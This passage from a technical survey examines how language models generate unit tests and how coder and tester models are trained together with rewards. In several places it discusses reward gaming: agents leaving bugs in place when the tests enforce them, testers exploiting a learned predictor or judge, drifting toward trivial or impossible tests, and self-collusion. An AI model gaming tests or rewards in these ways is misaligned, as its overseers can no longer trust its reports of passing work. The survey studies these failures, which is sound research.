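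In an example from SciPy, the injected fault reversed a check for whether an optional optimizer was missing, so calling the function with its default settings raised an error. The generated test asserted that the default call should raise an error. A person reading this test without the code might well have found it odd, but it met the generator's only requirements, which were that it pass and execute the changed lines.

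The experiment doesn't show how many wrong results the model copied initially and how many it introduced while revising. Charoosaei and colleagues suggest separating the two by testing generators that don't require tests to pass. They used only one model and artificial faults, some of them unrealistic. The rates varied widely between pull requests, so the percentages are less reliable than the finding that fault-enforcing tests outnumbered fault-revealing ones in all three projects.

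The researchers put the same faults into each later version of the project and reran the fault-enforcing tests. By the last version, between 83% and 91% of the tests still passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Nearly all the others were no longer counted because developers had rewritten the code that contained the fault. Only seven of the 2,480 tests came to detect the fault.

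Some of this persistence is unsurprising, because a written expected result doesn't change unless someone edits it. The researchers also put the fault back each time, so the percentages show how long a wrong test could block a fix, not how long a real bug would survive. The projects' own tests usually missed the fault. In SciPy, a developer-written test failed on the fault in at least one later version for 36% of the fault-enforcing tests, compared with 6% in Qiskit and 8% in pandas.

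Wrong tests can also accumulate. In a deliberately harsh simulation, the researchers kept adding faults and their tests as each project's history advanced, until some versions contained more than twenty faults. At the end, generated tests still enforced 83% to 92% of the faults. The project's own tests demonstrably caught 14% to 30%, with a further share that the researchers could not attribute to a particular fault.

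When a developer eventually repairs the code, a test that has passed for months fails, and the developer has to work out whether the new code or the old test is wrong. An agent in the same position may have a stronger incentive than a developer to leave the bug alone. If its reward requires the existing suite to pass and it cannot edit the tests, it receives less reward for correctly repairing f than for leaving it unchanged.

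## Measuring whether a test suite is good enough

A suite can pass and still enforce a fault, so researchers need other ways to judge it. They mainly use five measures:

- Execution success is whether the tests compile and run.
- Coverage is the share of the code that the tests execute. Line coverage counts lines, and branch coverage counts the possible outcomes of each decision, such as an "if" condition being true or false.
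- Accuracy is the share of tests whose expected results match the output of a reference solution, a program that researchers accept as correct.
- Mutation score, as before, is the share of altered versions of a correct program ("mutants") that the suite rejects.
- The last measure is the share of real wrong programs that the suite rejects, such as incorrect submissions to a programming contest.

### The measures on the running example

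A correct version of f might look like this:

```python
def f(numbers):
    best = abs(numbers[0])
    for n in numbers:
        if abs(n) > best:
            best = abs(n)
    return best
```

Deleting all three calls to `abs` produces the faulty program that returns the ordinary maximum. For the mutation score, suppose a tool makes three mutants of the correct program, each with one change: removing `abs` from the comparison, removing it from the line below, or changing `>` to `<`. The table shows how six tests perform, with coverage based on the five lines in the body of the correct program.

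| Test | Lines executed | Expected result right | Mutants rejected | Rejects the ordinary maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f([3]) == 3 | 4 of 5 | yes | 0 of 3 | no |
| f([3, 7]) == 7 | 5 of 5 | yes | 1 of 3 | no |
| f([-5, 2]) == 5 | 4 of 5 | yes | 1 of 3 | yes |
| f([2, -5]) == 5 | 5 of 5 | yes | 3 of 3 | yes |
| f([-5, 2]) == 2 | 4 of 5 | no | 2 of 3 | no |
| f([-5, 2]) == 7 | 4 of 5 | no | 3 of 3 | yes |

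All six tests run, so we can't distinguish them by whether they run. The test f([3, 7]) == 7 reaches full line and branch coverage on both the correct program and the faulty one, and passes on both. It has better coverage of the correct program than f([-5, 2]) == 5, which does find the fault. Coverage doesn't depend on the expected result, so it would be the same whether a test expected 7 or checked nothing.

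Measuring accuracy catches the two wrong tests, but `f([3]) == 3` still gets a perfect accuracy score. The test expecting 7 gets a perfect mutation score because it rejects every program, including the correct one. Adding it to any suite would raise that suite's mutation score to 100%. Researchers therefore usually compute the score only from tests that pass on the correct program.

Checking tests against a single correct program can still let over-strict tests through. Liang and colleagues give the example of a sorting test that demands a particular order among items with equal keys. If the task never required that order, the test is wrong, but it will pass on a reference solution that happens to produce it. They recommend running each suite T on a pool of independently checked correct programs and a pool of faulty ones, and reporting two numbers:

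RejectLegal(T) = correct programs that fail T / all correct programs

DetectFault(T) = faulty programs that fail T / all faulty programs

Suppose the first pool contains the correct program and the second contains the three mutants and the ordinary maximum. The test f([-5, 2]) == 7 scores 1 on both pools. The weak test f([3, 7]) == 7 scores 0 on the first and 0.25 on the second, and f([2, -5]) == 5 scores 0 and 1, the best possible result. These scores are only as reliable as the pools, and for many tasks nobody has several correct programs available.

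### Mutants and real mistakes

A mutant usually contains one small change, but a model that misreads a task makes the same mistake throughout its program. The ordinary-maximum program lacks all three calls to abs, so a tool that makes one change per mutant would never produce it. So f([-5, 2]) == 5 can catch the misreading but reject no more mutants than f([3, 7]) == 7. Models also choose algorithms that are wrong or too slow, and changing one operator rarely reproduces either mistake.

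Some mutants are still correct. Deleting only the first abs in f changes no result, because the loop examines the first number again. No valid test can reject this mutant, so a score below 100% doesn't always mean the suite has a gap.

Mutation score is still a better measure than coverage of whether a test checks anything. A replication study reviewed by Liang and colleagues found that both measures can help compare models when it is reasonable to assume the existing code is correct. They were less reliable for judging how well tests find bugs already in the code, which is what matters when a model tests its own program.

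Real wrong programs avoid some of these problems, but the score then depends on which mistakes are in the pool.

### Combining accuracy and mutation score

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLMs for Unit Test Generation from Real-World Functions*, introduced UnLeakedTestBench, a set of 3,909 Python functions from public code. They kept only functions with a cyclomatic complexity of at least 10 (roughly, ten independent paths through the code) and removed those whose tests they found in public training data. They compared 12 models on this benchmark and on TestEval, an older one built from 210 LeetCode programs. These are the averages across the models:

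| Measure | TestEval | UnLeakedTestBench |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.8% | 41.3% |
| Statement coverage | 92.2% | 45.1% |
| Branch coverage | 82.0% | 30.2% |
| Mutation score | 49.7% | 40.2% |

On TestEval, the tests executed nearly all the code but failed to detect half the mutants. Huang and colleagues removed functions with public tests from their main benchmark and put them in a companion benchmark, where accuracy was 47.1% and the mutation score was 50.8%. They attribute the higher scores on the companion benchmark to memorisation, though functions with published tests may also be easier to test.

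Wang, Yan and colleagues multiply accuracy by mutation score to get a single number. On a tenth of UnLeakedTestBench, their trained 3-billion-parameter tester scored 30.86% × 49.56% = 15.29%, and an untrained 7-billion-parameter model scored 28.73% × 51.25% = 14.72%. The smaller model therefore ranks higher, although the larger one rejected slightly more mutants.

They describe the product as the proportion of tests that are both valid and able to find faults, which isn't quite right, because mutation score counts mutants rather than tests. Suppose one suite contains f([2, -5]) == 5 and f([-5, 2]) == 7. Half of its tests are accurate and the accurate one rejects every mutant, so the product is 50%. A second suite contains f([3]) == 3 and f([3, 7]) == 7. Both of its tests are accurate but they reject only 33% of the mutants, so the product is 33%. The first suite scores higher, even though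 no correct program can pass it. The product is a reasonable way to rank testers if somebody will later remove the invalid tests, but a poor way to choose a suite that will be used unchanged.

A model that codes better doesn't always get a higher composite score. Across their 12 models, Huang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.79 between coding ability and test accuracy on UnLeakedTestBench. But Wang, Yan and colleagues found an exception when they evaluated two models from an earlier project that trained one model to write both code and tests. The 14-billion-parameter model averaged 68.1% on coding and 17.1% on the composite score, while the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 58.3% and 21.3%. The smaller model was built on a reasoning model, which may explain its better tests.

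### How poor suites distort training

Ye, Liu and colleagues, in *Themis*, measured suites by the share of wrong programs they reject, then trained coders on the same suites. They had tried coverage and other standard criteria for choosing tests and found them ineffective on contest problems. Their system builds a suite in four steps:

1. A model reads the problem and writes a program that checks whether an input obeys its limits, for example that a list has between 1 and 50 numbers.
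2. The model writes another program that generates ordinary, extreme and complicated inputs.
3. The system discards inputs that break the limits and runs a reference solution on the rest to get the expected results.
4. Models of several sizes, prompted to imitate programmers of different skill, write wrong solutions. The system keeps the tests that expose them, along with some of the longest and shortest inputs and a random selection.

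The last step in *Themis* cuts a suite to about 20 tests, on average a fifth of its full size. On problems from TACO, a collection of programming contest tasks, the original tests rejected 89.3% of the wrong programs. When DeepSeek-R1 wrote the generators, the full *Themis* suites rejected 95.6% and the reduced ones 94.7%. When a 3-billion-parameter model wrote them, the full suites rejected 87.3% and the reduced ones 86.9%, both worse than the original tests.

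Models generated these wrong programs in the same way as the programs used to shorten the suites, which gave the shortened suites some advantage. The figures also don't measure how well the suites would catch mistakes in real contest submissions.

In one experiment, Ye and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter coder on 10,000 random problems from KodCode, a synthetic dataset that comes with tests. The average reward rose quickly towards 1, leaving almost no difference between programs for GRPO to learn from. This table gives the coder's score on LiveCodeBench and its average over three benchmarks:

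| Training | LiveCodeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.9 | 57.2 |
| Random problems | 16.4 | 56.7 |
| After removing easy problems and those with few tests | 17.5 | 57.7 |
| Filtered problems with *Themis* tests | 19.4 | 58.8 |

Ye and colleagues blame the poor result in the second row on wrong programs that passed. But easy problems would also push the reward towards 1, and the filter removed those as well as thinly tested problems. The last two rows are better evidence that the tests themselves matter. On TACO, replacing the original tests with those from *Themis* raised the averages of four 7-billion-parameter models by 0.8 to 1.8 points. One of these gains is recalculated from the benchmark scores because the printed average doesn't match them.

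They also describe "slow positives", programs that give correct answers but take too long. A version of f that compares every number with every other number would pass all the valid tests in the running example but could be too slow to use on a list of a million numbers. Only a test with a long input and a time limit would expose it, and a suite can reach full coverage without such a test.

### Agent-written tests in open-source projects

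Most of these measures require running the tests, which is difficult across thousands of projects. Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Test Presence*, instead analysed the text of test files from open-source pull requests. They collected 179,732 files from agents' pull requests and 24,941 from people's. People may have edited some of the agents' files before merging them.

Jhanglani and colleagues called an assertion strong if it checked something specific, such as an exact value, and weak if it checked only that a value existed or was true. In the files written by people, 88.1% of assertions were strong, compared with 85.4% in an equally large random sample of agents' files. However, the analysis could not parse the plain "assert" statements common in pytest, a Python testing tool, and it recognised assertions in only 1,730 of the human files. The researchers say this invalidates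 a direct comparison of assertion strength. An assertion that counts as strong can also be wrong, for example if it checks for an exact value copied from the output of faulty code.

Agents' test files contained an average of 0.62 kinds of standard edge-case input, such as zero or an empty list, compared with 0.32 for people's. But the analysis counted only values written directly into a function call, so it would miss an empty list that the test first stored in a variable. It also found no negative inputs in either group, probably because Python's parser represents -1 as a minus sign applied to 1, and the analysis looked for a single constant. It would therefore miss the negative inputs that reveal the fault in f.

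Agents' files also had more signs of flaky tests, which can pass on one run and fail on the next with the same code. The analysis found 0.41 warning signs, such as random values or file access, per agent file, compared with 0.30 per file written by people. The reported results include no repeated runs to confirm how many of these tests were flaky, and no coverage or mutation scores.

### Predicting the results instead of running the tests

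In *RM-RF* (2026), Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues trained models to predict from the code alone whether a test suite would still compile and run after a new test was added, whether its coverage would rise and whether its mutation score would rise. They labelled about 22,000 training examples in Java, Python and Go by running the tests.

The best model had an average F1 score of 0.69 out of 1. F1 combines the share of positive cases a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right. Prediction is appealing because it is faster. One model made all its predictions in under three hours, while building the projects and running the tests took several days.

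Bruches and colleagues then compared predictions with real results for tests by six models. They counted a test as useful if it ran successfully and raised either coverage or the mutation score. These are the shares of useful tests for three of the models, with the measured share first and the predicted share second:

| Test writer | Go | Java | Python | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67% / 41% | 7% / 27% | 19% / 28% | 36% / 33% |
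| Qwen3-Coder | 52% / 34% | 2% / 13% | 18% / 26% | 30% / 27% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 17% / 41% | 1% / 14% | 4% / 22% | 8% / 27% |

The table doesn't support the paper's conclusion that the predictor can replace test runs without losing accuracy. GPT-5's predicted and actual overall figures are close only because the predictor's underestimate for Go offset its overestimates for Java and Python. For Go, it gave GPT-5 and Gemini the same score, although GPT-5's tests were useful four times as often as Gemini's.

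Bruches and colleagues have not used the predictor as a training reward. If someone did, a tester could get a higher reward by writing tests that score well on the predictor without being useful. This is a prediction, but DeepSeek-AI avoided neural judges for its reasoning tasks after seeing models exploit them.

### When the measure becomes the reward

A measure that ranks existing tests reasonably well may stop doing so once a tester trains to maximise it. Rewarding coverage would encourage tests with no assertions, because calling f([3, 7]) and ignoring the result gives full coverage and cannot fail on a wrong answer. This prediction follows from the definition of coverage, but these experiments did not demonstrate it.

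Wang, Yan and colleagues provide direct evidence about accuracy from an experiment with a validity-only reward. As the tester drifted towards trivial tests, the coder's training reward rose because the tests had become easy. The reward was therefore misleading for both models.

Rewarding mutation score without checking validity would favour the test f([-5, 2]) == 7. Even with a validity check, a tester could specialise in catching the few kinds of change that the mutation tool makes, or write tests that require accidental details of the reference solution. These are also predictions. In the closest experiment, Wang, Yan and colleagues tried a failure-only reward, and the tester's product of accuracy and mutation score was 3.94%, against 7.14% when validity counted for half the reward. But that reward used the coder's own programs rather than mutants (a method described later does train on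 mutation score).

### Testing the tester

During joint training, a tester's reward also depends on the coder it faces. If more programs fail its tests, the tests may have improved or the coder may have got worse. The tester could also learn to target one coder's recurring mistake. If that coder always returns the ordinary maximum, a test input with a large negative number followed by a small positive one will expose the mistake every time, and training gives the tester no incentive to learn other tests.

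Liang and colleagues recommend freezing the tester after training, then evaluating it on new tasks and on errors it didn't train on. The same tester then checks every program, and the new tasks show whether it learned more than the answers to its training problems. The faulty programs should include some from other model families, because related models may misread a task in the same way. To find out whether adapting to a live coder helped, researchers also need to compare the tester with one trained on a fixed collection of wrong programs with the same budget.

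Wang, Yan and colleagues did part of this by using their frozen tester to choose among programs from an untrained coder. The average score was 65.8%, compared with 65.1% when the untrained model wrote the tests. The coder and the tester both came from the Qwen2.5-Coder family, so the small gain may not carry over to programs by other models.

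## Joint training checked against trusted tests or solutions

Of the five simple tester rewards compared earlier, only one singled out f([-5, 2]) == 5. It rewarded tests that a correct program passes and a faulty one fails. Computing such a reward requires identifying which programs are correct. The methods below do this using trusted data, meaning ground-truth tests or reference solutions supplied with each training task. They differ in which kind they use, and a method presented as not needing one kind may depend heavily on the other.

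### CURE and its measure of a useful test

CURE, the method of Wang, Yang and colleagues, trains one model in both roles. The tester sees only the task description. Each training step works as follows:

1. The model writes 16 programs for a task and, separately, 16 tests.
2. A computer runs every program on those tests and on the task's ground-truth tests.
3. CURE labels a program correct if it passes all the ground-truth tests, and wrong if it fails any.
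4. Each program's reward is the number of ground-truth tests it passes.
5. Each generated test's reward depends on which of the labelled programs pass it.
6. Training updates the model on the programs and then on the tests.

The paper says that CURE needs no ground-truth code, and these steps use no reference solution. But ground-truth tests supply the coder's whole reward and determine which programs count as correct when CURE scores the tester.

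The tester's reward comes from an analysis of Best-of-N selection, which keeps the program that passes the most generated tests. Take one correct program and one wrong one, and run both on a generated test. The analysis uses three probabilities:

- p_u is the probability that the generated test is correct.
- p_01 is the probability that a wrong program passes a correct test.
- p_00 is the probability that a wrong program passes a wrong test.

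It also assumes that a correct program passes every correct test and fails every wrong one. The correct program then gains a point on its rival when the test is correct and the wrong program fails it, which has probability p_u(1 − p_01). It loses a point when the test is wrong and the wrong program passes it, which has probability (1 − p_u)p_00. In all other cases the two programs tie. The average gain per test is therefore

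μ = p_u(1 − p_01) − (1 − p_u)p_00.

Suppose the wrong program returns the ordinary maximum. The test f([-5, 2]) == 5 gives the correct program a point, and the copied test f([-5, 2]) == 2 takes one away. The two programs tie on the trivial test f([3]) == 3 and on the test expecting 7, so neither test affects the choice.

Wang, Yang and colleagues prove that if μ is positive, the probability that the correct program passes more tests than the wrong one approaches 1 as the number of tests, m, grows. It is at least 1 − e^(−μ²m/8). If μ is negative, the same probability approaches 0. Two invented cases show the difference:

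| | p_u | p_01 | p_00 | μ | Correct program ahead after 1 test | After 16 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly good tester | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.30 − 0.04 = 0.26 | 30% | 96% |
| Poor tester | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.09 − 0.35 = −0.26 | 9% | 3% |

With the poor tester, the wrong program is ahead 35% of the time after one test and about 93% of the time after sixteen, so writing more tests makes the selection worse. The last column is calculated directly from the theorem's assumptions. The theorem's own lower bound is much looser. For the fairly good tester, it guarantees only 13% after sixteen tests and reaches 95% after 355.

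The proof keeps the two programs fixed and treats the tests as independent draws with the same probabilities. That is reasonable for a single task, because the model writes each test separately from the same prompt, but the probabilities change from task to task. If a model usually reads "largest absolute value" as "largest value", then on that task p_u is low and p_00 is high, and μ may be negative even though its average over all tasks is well above zero. Extra tests therefore do harm on tasks the model consistently misreads, although they help on tasks it understands.

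### Scoring individual tests

CURE rewards each test for its estimated contribution to μ. In the paper's verbal description, a test that every correct program passes earns a point for each wrong program that fails it. If any correct program fails the test, the test loses a point for each wrong program that passes it.

Suppose the model has written two correct versions of f, one that returns the ordinary maximum and one that returns the absolute value of the first number. The table compares the rule in words with the printed formula.

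| Test | Correct programs that pass | Wrong programs that pass | Reward as described | Reward as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f([2, -5]) == 5 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 2 | 0 |
| f([-5, 2]) == 5 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 | −1 |
| f([3]) == 3 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 | −2 |
| f([-5, 2]) == 7 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 | 0 |
| f([-5, 2]) == 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | −1 | −1 |

The rule as stated in words ranks the tests sensibly. A perfect test earns 2, trivial and impossible tests earn 0, and the copied test earns less than 0.

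The printed formula is meant to check whether all the correct programs pass, but it multiplies over all the programs. Each wrong program contributes a factor of zero, so a single one cancels the whole positive part of the reward, and an impossible test earns the same reward as a perfect one. The derivation in the paper's appendix repeats this product. The error is probably in the notation rather than in the training, because the accuracy of the model's tests rose by 37.8 percentage points on average, which would be surprising if impossible tests had earned the top reward.

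Even the rule in words has a gap when all 16 programs are wrong. Every test then satisfies the first condition, because there is no correct program that could fail it, and an impossible test would earn the full 16 points. Unless the software treats this case separately, CURE would reward bad tests on the tasks that the coder can't solve.

Weak trusted tests cause a different problem. Suppose the only trusted tests for f are f([3]) == 3 and f([3, 7]) == 7. The program that returns the ordinary maximum passes both, so CURE labels it correct, while the program that returns the absolute value of the first number fails the second. The test f([-5, 2]) == 5 then loses a point, because the program labeled correct fails it and the one labeled wrong passes. The copied test, f([-5, 2]) == 2, earns 0. The tester would learn to prefer the copied test because the trusted tests failed to catch the error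 in the ordinary-maximum program.

### What CURE achieved

Wang, Yang and colleagues trained general-purpose models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on 4,500 contest problems. Single-attempt coding accuracy rose by 5.3 points on average, far less than test accuracy did, and Best-of-N accuracy rose by 9.0 points. The contrast between tests and code was greatest on Codeforces problems, where the 14-billion-parameter model's tests went from 20.7% to 82.3% correct and its programs from 7.3% to 12.1%. Some of the improvement in the tests may come from the model choosing easier inputs, since it is prompted to start with an input it can "reliably handle" and to choose another if it is unsure of the output.

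Tests distinguished correct programs from wrong ones better under CURE's reward than under a simpler one that rewarded any test all the correct programs passed. In an experiment with the 14-billion-parameter model, wrong programs passed 42.2% of correct tests and 14.7% of wrong tests under the simpler reward, compared with 36.5% and 9.1% under CURE's. If 70% of the tests were correct in both cases, μ would be 0.36 under the simpler reward and 0.42 under CURE's.

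The trained tester also helped select programs written by models from another family. When a 4-billion-parameter model trained with CURE wrote the tests for choosing among GPT-4o-mini's programs, accuracy was 5.5 points higher on average than when GPT-4o-mini wrote its own. The gain for GPT-4.1-mini was 1.8 points.

In another experiment, the same tester supplied the rewards for training a 14-billion-parameter model. The gains were comparable to those from ground-truth tests. Wang, Yang and colleagues call this label-free reinforcement learning. Training the 14-billion-parameter model needed no labels, but the tester had already learned from tasks with ground-truth tests. The experiment supports the claim that a tester trained on trusted data can later stand in for that data.

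### Code-A1's opposing rewards

Code-A1, a method from Wang, Yan and colleagues, trains two models, a coder and a tester, and the tester sees the program it is testing. For each task, the coder writes eight programs, and the tester writes eight suites of five tests for each program. The tester's prompt always labels the program "Buggy Code", even when it is correct, which might make the tester less likely to treat the program as correct.

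Before scoring anything, Code-A1 runs each test's input on a reference solution. If the test's expected result is wrong, Code-A1 replaces it with the reference solution's output and keeps the test. It discards duplicates and inputs that cause an error. Here the copied test f([-5, 2]) == 2 and the test expecting 7 both become f([-5, 2]) == 5. The coder therefore never trains on an expected result that contradicts the reference solution.

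Code-A1 also stores past failures for each task in what Wang, Yan and colleagues call the Mistake Book. When a program fails a test, the test enters the book, or its count goes up by one if it is already there. Each later pass lowers the count, and the test leaves the book when the count reaches zero.

Let H be the share of stored tests that a program passes, N the share of new tests it passes, and V the share of the tester's tests that were valid before any correction. With the weights used in the main experiments, the rewards are

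coder: 0.5(H + N)

tester: 0.5V + 0.5 × 0.5(H − N + 1).

If a program passes 80% of the stored tests and 40% of the new ones, and three of the five new tests were valid as written, the coder's reward is 0.6 and the tester's is 0.3 + 0.35 = 0.65. If the task has no stored tests yet, the coder's reward is N and the tester's is 0.5V + 0.5(1 − N).

On a new task, a suite containing only the good test, f([-5, 2]) == 5, earns the tester 1 against the program that returns the ordinary maximum. Each of the three bad tests earns 0.5. The trivial test earns it for being valid, and the copied test and the test expecting 7 earn it because the faulty program fails them once they are corrected.

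Training compares the eight suites written for the same program, and H is the same for all of them, so it cancels out of their advantages. It therefore can't reward new tests for being harder than the old ones, which is the purpose Wang, Yan and colleagues give for it. The balance of the reward does change once a task has stored tests. A given change in N then counts half as much as the same change in V, whereas on a new task the two count equally.

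The store seems to help the coder more than the tester. Without it, the 1.5-billion-parameter coder's average fell from 56.95 to 55.78, while the tester's product of accuracy and mutation score fell only from 7.14 to 6.99. The proposed explanation is that coders forget fixes unless they see old failures again.

### Code-A1's results

The experiments used 9,688 difficult problems from KodCode and three sizes of the same coding model. In the self-play setup, one model wrote both the programs and the tests, but it didn't see any program when writing the tests. The figures are averages over three coding benchmarks.

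| Training | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.21 | 60.84 | 68.35 |
| Ground-truth tests | 56.23 | 65.14 | 70.37 |
| Self-play | 55.88 | 64.67 | 70.39 |
| Code-A1 | 56.95 | 66.15 | 70.72 |

Code-A1 scores highest at every model size, but at 7 billion parameters the three trained models are within 0.35 points of each other. The paper gives one score for each arrangement and doesn't report how scores vary across repeated training runs, so a gap that small could be chance. The paper also calls the ground-truth tests human-annotated, but KodCode's creators describe it as a synthetic dataset, so the result doesn't establish that Code-A1 matches careful human testing.

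Changing the weights on validity and difficulty shows why the tester's reward needs both. Rewarding validity alone led to trivial tests, while rewarding difficulty alone cut the tester's composite score to 3.94, barely above the untrained model's 3.63. The reference solution was still correcting the tests' expected results, which protected the coder from errors but did not teach the tester to calculate those results correctly.

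To separate the effect of test quality from that of training the coder and tester together, Wang, Yan and colleagues had different testers write fixed test suites, then trained a fresh 1.5-billion-parameter coder on each. The coder trained on the trained Code-A1 tester's suite averaged 56.75, almost the same as with live joint training. The coder trained on the untrained tester's suite averaged 55.40, so even those tests gave nearly three-quarters of the gain over no training.

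### Other divisions of labour

Lee, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *Learning to Generate Unit Test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, also train two models but hide the programs from the tester. Their method, UTRL, scores a whole test suite at once. It first discards the tests that a reference solution fails. The discrimination part of the reward is the share of the coder's programs that fail at least one remaining test. In the paper's example, three of five tests remain, and four of six programs fail at least one of them, so this part of the reward is 0.667.

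The other part of the tester's reward in UTRL is for validity. UTRL divides the number of valid tests by the number written, or by a fixed minimum if the tester wrote fewer. Without the minimum, a tester could get full marks by writing one trivial test. If the minimum were ten, f([3]) == 3 alone would score 0.1 instead of 1. The coder's reward is the share of valid tests its code passes.

UTRL trains the two models in turn. After the coder's first round of training, the tester's discrimination reward dropped from 0.626 to 0.375, because the new programs were harder to find faults in. Further training raised it to 0.447, and a third round brought no notable improvement. The 4-billion-parameter coder finally scored 15.3% on contest problems from TACO, compared with 15.9% for the same model trained on ground-truth tests. Lee and colleagues never gave UTRL's coder those tests, so this is good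 evidence that reference solutions can replace ground-truth tests in training.

*ATGen* trains only the tester, which sees the task and a wrong program, and keeps the coder, GPT-4o-mini, fixed. When the tester can already expose a program, *ATGen* samples more programs from GPT-4o-mini and looks for one that passes the tester's latest test but fails the human-written ones. This selection makes the programs harder to expose as training goes on. A tester trained instead on subtle bugs that GPT-4o-mini was asked to plant exposed 32.7% of the wrong programs, compared with 36.2% for the tester trained with selection.

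An experiment with fixed wrong programs shows how hard it is to write tests that have both an input that exposes the fault and a correct expected result. When training rewarded the two separately, 62.6% of the inputs exposed the fault but only 44.7% of the expected results were correct. When it rewarded only tests that had both, the figures were 47.5% and 67.7%. About 30% of tests had both in either case.

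Most of *ATGen*'s improvement came before the opponent started to adapt. Without training, its 7-billion-parameter tester wrote a correct test that exposed the fault 14.4% of the time. That rose to 34.0% after training on a fixed set of wrong programs, and to 37.0% when training kept replacing the programs whose faults it could expose with harder ones.

In *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) return to using one model as both coder and tester, but they show the tester the program. In the first stage of their method, TCS, a test earns a reward of 1 if its expected result agrees with the reference solution and it isn't a copy of an example in the task description. The second stage begins when about 75% of the tests meet this standard. The tester then sees only wrong programs from recent training steps, and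 a test earns 1 only if the reference solution passes it and the wrong program fails it.

When training started with the second reward, a 1.5-billion-parameter model earned almost nothing for many steps because it rarely met both conditions by chance. The first stage gives the model something easier to learn. Its validity reward can encourage trivial tests, but the second stage stops rewarding them.

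Xu and colleagues also prove a theorem about selection. Let α be the probability that the reference solution fails a generated test. For each wrong program, there is some probability that the reference solution passes a generated test and the wrong program fails it. Let δ be the smallest of these probabilities. If δ is greater than α and at least one candidate is correct, the risk of choosing a wrong program shrinks exponentially as the number of tests grows. This condition is stricter than CURE's. The fairly good tester in the earlier table has α = 0.4 and δ = 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so it fails the TCS condition even though μ is positive. The TCS proof counts every wrong test as a possible point for the wrong program, whereas μ leaves out wrong tests that no program passes, such as the test expecting 7.

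On LiveCodeBench, TCS raised a 7-billion-parameter model's single-attempt accuracy from 28.6% to 37.0%. Training the model to imitate checked examples from a larger one gave 32.1%. With 32 programs to choose from and one generated test for each, TCS raised accuracy from 43.0% to 48.8%. Before training, the benchmark's public tests alone gave 46.0%, and adding the model's own tests raised this only to 46.2%.

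The five methods compare as follows. ("Valid" here means that the reference solution passes the test.)

| Method | Models trained | Tester sees the program | Tester's reward | Coder's reward | Trusted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CURE | one, both roles | no | correct programs pass, wrong ones fail | ground-truth tests passed | ground-truth tests |
| Code-A1 | two | yes | valid tests, plus tests the program fails | corrected generated tests passed, old and new | reference solutions |
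| UTRL | two | no | valid tests, plus programs exposed | valid generated tests passed | reference solutions |
| ATGen | tester only | yes | right result, program fails, correct format | none | reference solutions and human-written tests |
| TCS | one, both roles | yes | valid tests first, then valid tests the program fails | all ground-truth tests passed | reference solutions and ground-truth tests |

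### Separate models or trusted data

Wang, Yan and colleagues say that separating the two models prevents self-collusion. Their self-play baseline helps to test this because it used the reference solution in the same way as Code-A1. Code-A1 beat self-play in coding by 1.1 points at the smallest model size, 1.5 at the middle size and 0.3 at the largest. Its testers' composite scores were higher by at most 0.4. These small gains may not come from separation, since Code-A1's tester also saw the programs, and the two-model version did worse than self-play when they were hidden.

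In TCS, a single model reads its own program before testing it, a case missing from those experiments. The model became better at coding, and its tests became more useful for choosing programs, even though this arrangement is the dangerous one according to the collusion argument. This is probably because generated tests never affect the coder's reward in TCS, so the model gains nothing as a coder from writing easy ones. TCS therefore shows that one model can safely see its own code when trusted tests determine the coder's reward, but not what would happen if the model's own tests determined it.

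Lee and colleagues compared UTRL, which trains separate models to write code and tests, with CURE, which trains one model to do both. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter base model on the same number of contest problems as CURE had used, then had each tester choose among 32 programs by another model. UTRL's tests led to 14.1% accuracy and CURE's to 9.7%. Using separate models may explain the gap, but UTRL also writes a whole suite of tests where CURE writes one at a time, and the two use different trusted data. The testers were nearly level in how closely their rankings of programs agreed with the ground-truth ranking, with correlations of 0.593 and 0.576.

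None of these experiments removes the trusted data while keeping two models with opposing rewards. The formulas suggest that without a reference solution, Code-A1 could neither measure the tests' validity nor correct their expected results, and the tester's reward would depend only on how often programs fail. The tester would then earn the maximum reward for the test f([-5, 2]) == 7 against every program. Whenever the tester wrote the copied test, the coder would earn more for returning 2. Having two models would prevent neither problem, because the tester can earn the reward for impossible tests on its own and two models can share the same misreading. Most of the protection in these methods therefore appears to come from the trusted data.

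The trusted data can still be wrong or too strict. The triplet task that Wang, Yan and colleagues used as an example doesn't specify the order of the triplets. The reference solution lists them in sorted order, and one of the trained tester's tests requires exactly [[-2, 0, 2], [-2, 1, 1]]. A correct program that listed the same two triplets in the opposite order would fail. Code-A1 would count the test as valid and could keep it in the store of past failures, and the coder would learn to match the reference solution's order even though the task doesn't require it.

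The need for trusted data also limits which tasks a method can use. Xu and colleagues began with 25,433 problems from TACO. Only 10,605 had at least 50 tests, and 7,918 of those had a submitted solution. They kept the 6,318 for which at least one solution passed every test, about a quarter of the original collection. Researchers disagree about whether tests or solutions are scarcer. Wang, Yang and colleagues avoid reference solutions because they consider them costly to collect, while Lee and colleagues avoid ground-truth tests and consider solutions plentiful. Lee and colleagues are probably right about contest problems, for which thousands of people have submitted programs. A new feature in a private codebase may have neither trusted tests nor reference solutions, and ZeroCoder, a later method, tries to train both roles without them.

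## Joint training without trusted tests or solutions

Without trusted tests or reference solutions, the main evidence left is the execution matrix. *ZeroCoder* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses it to train one model as both coder and tester. A selector uses the matrix to pick the programs and tests that are probably correct, and these picks serve as the training labels.

The matrix alone is not enough to determine which answers are right, so every selector relies on an assumption about how mistakes are distributed. Any errors that assumption causes carry over into training.

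### Choosing programs by agreement

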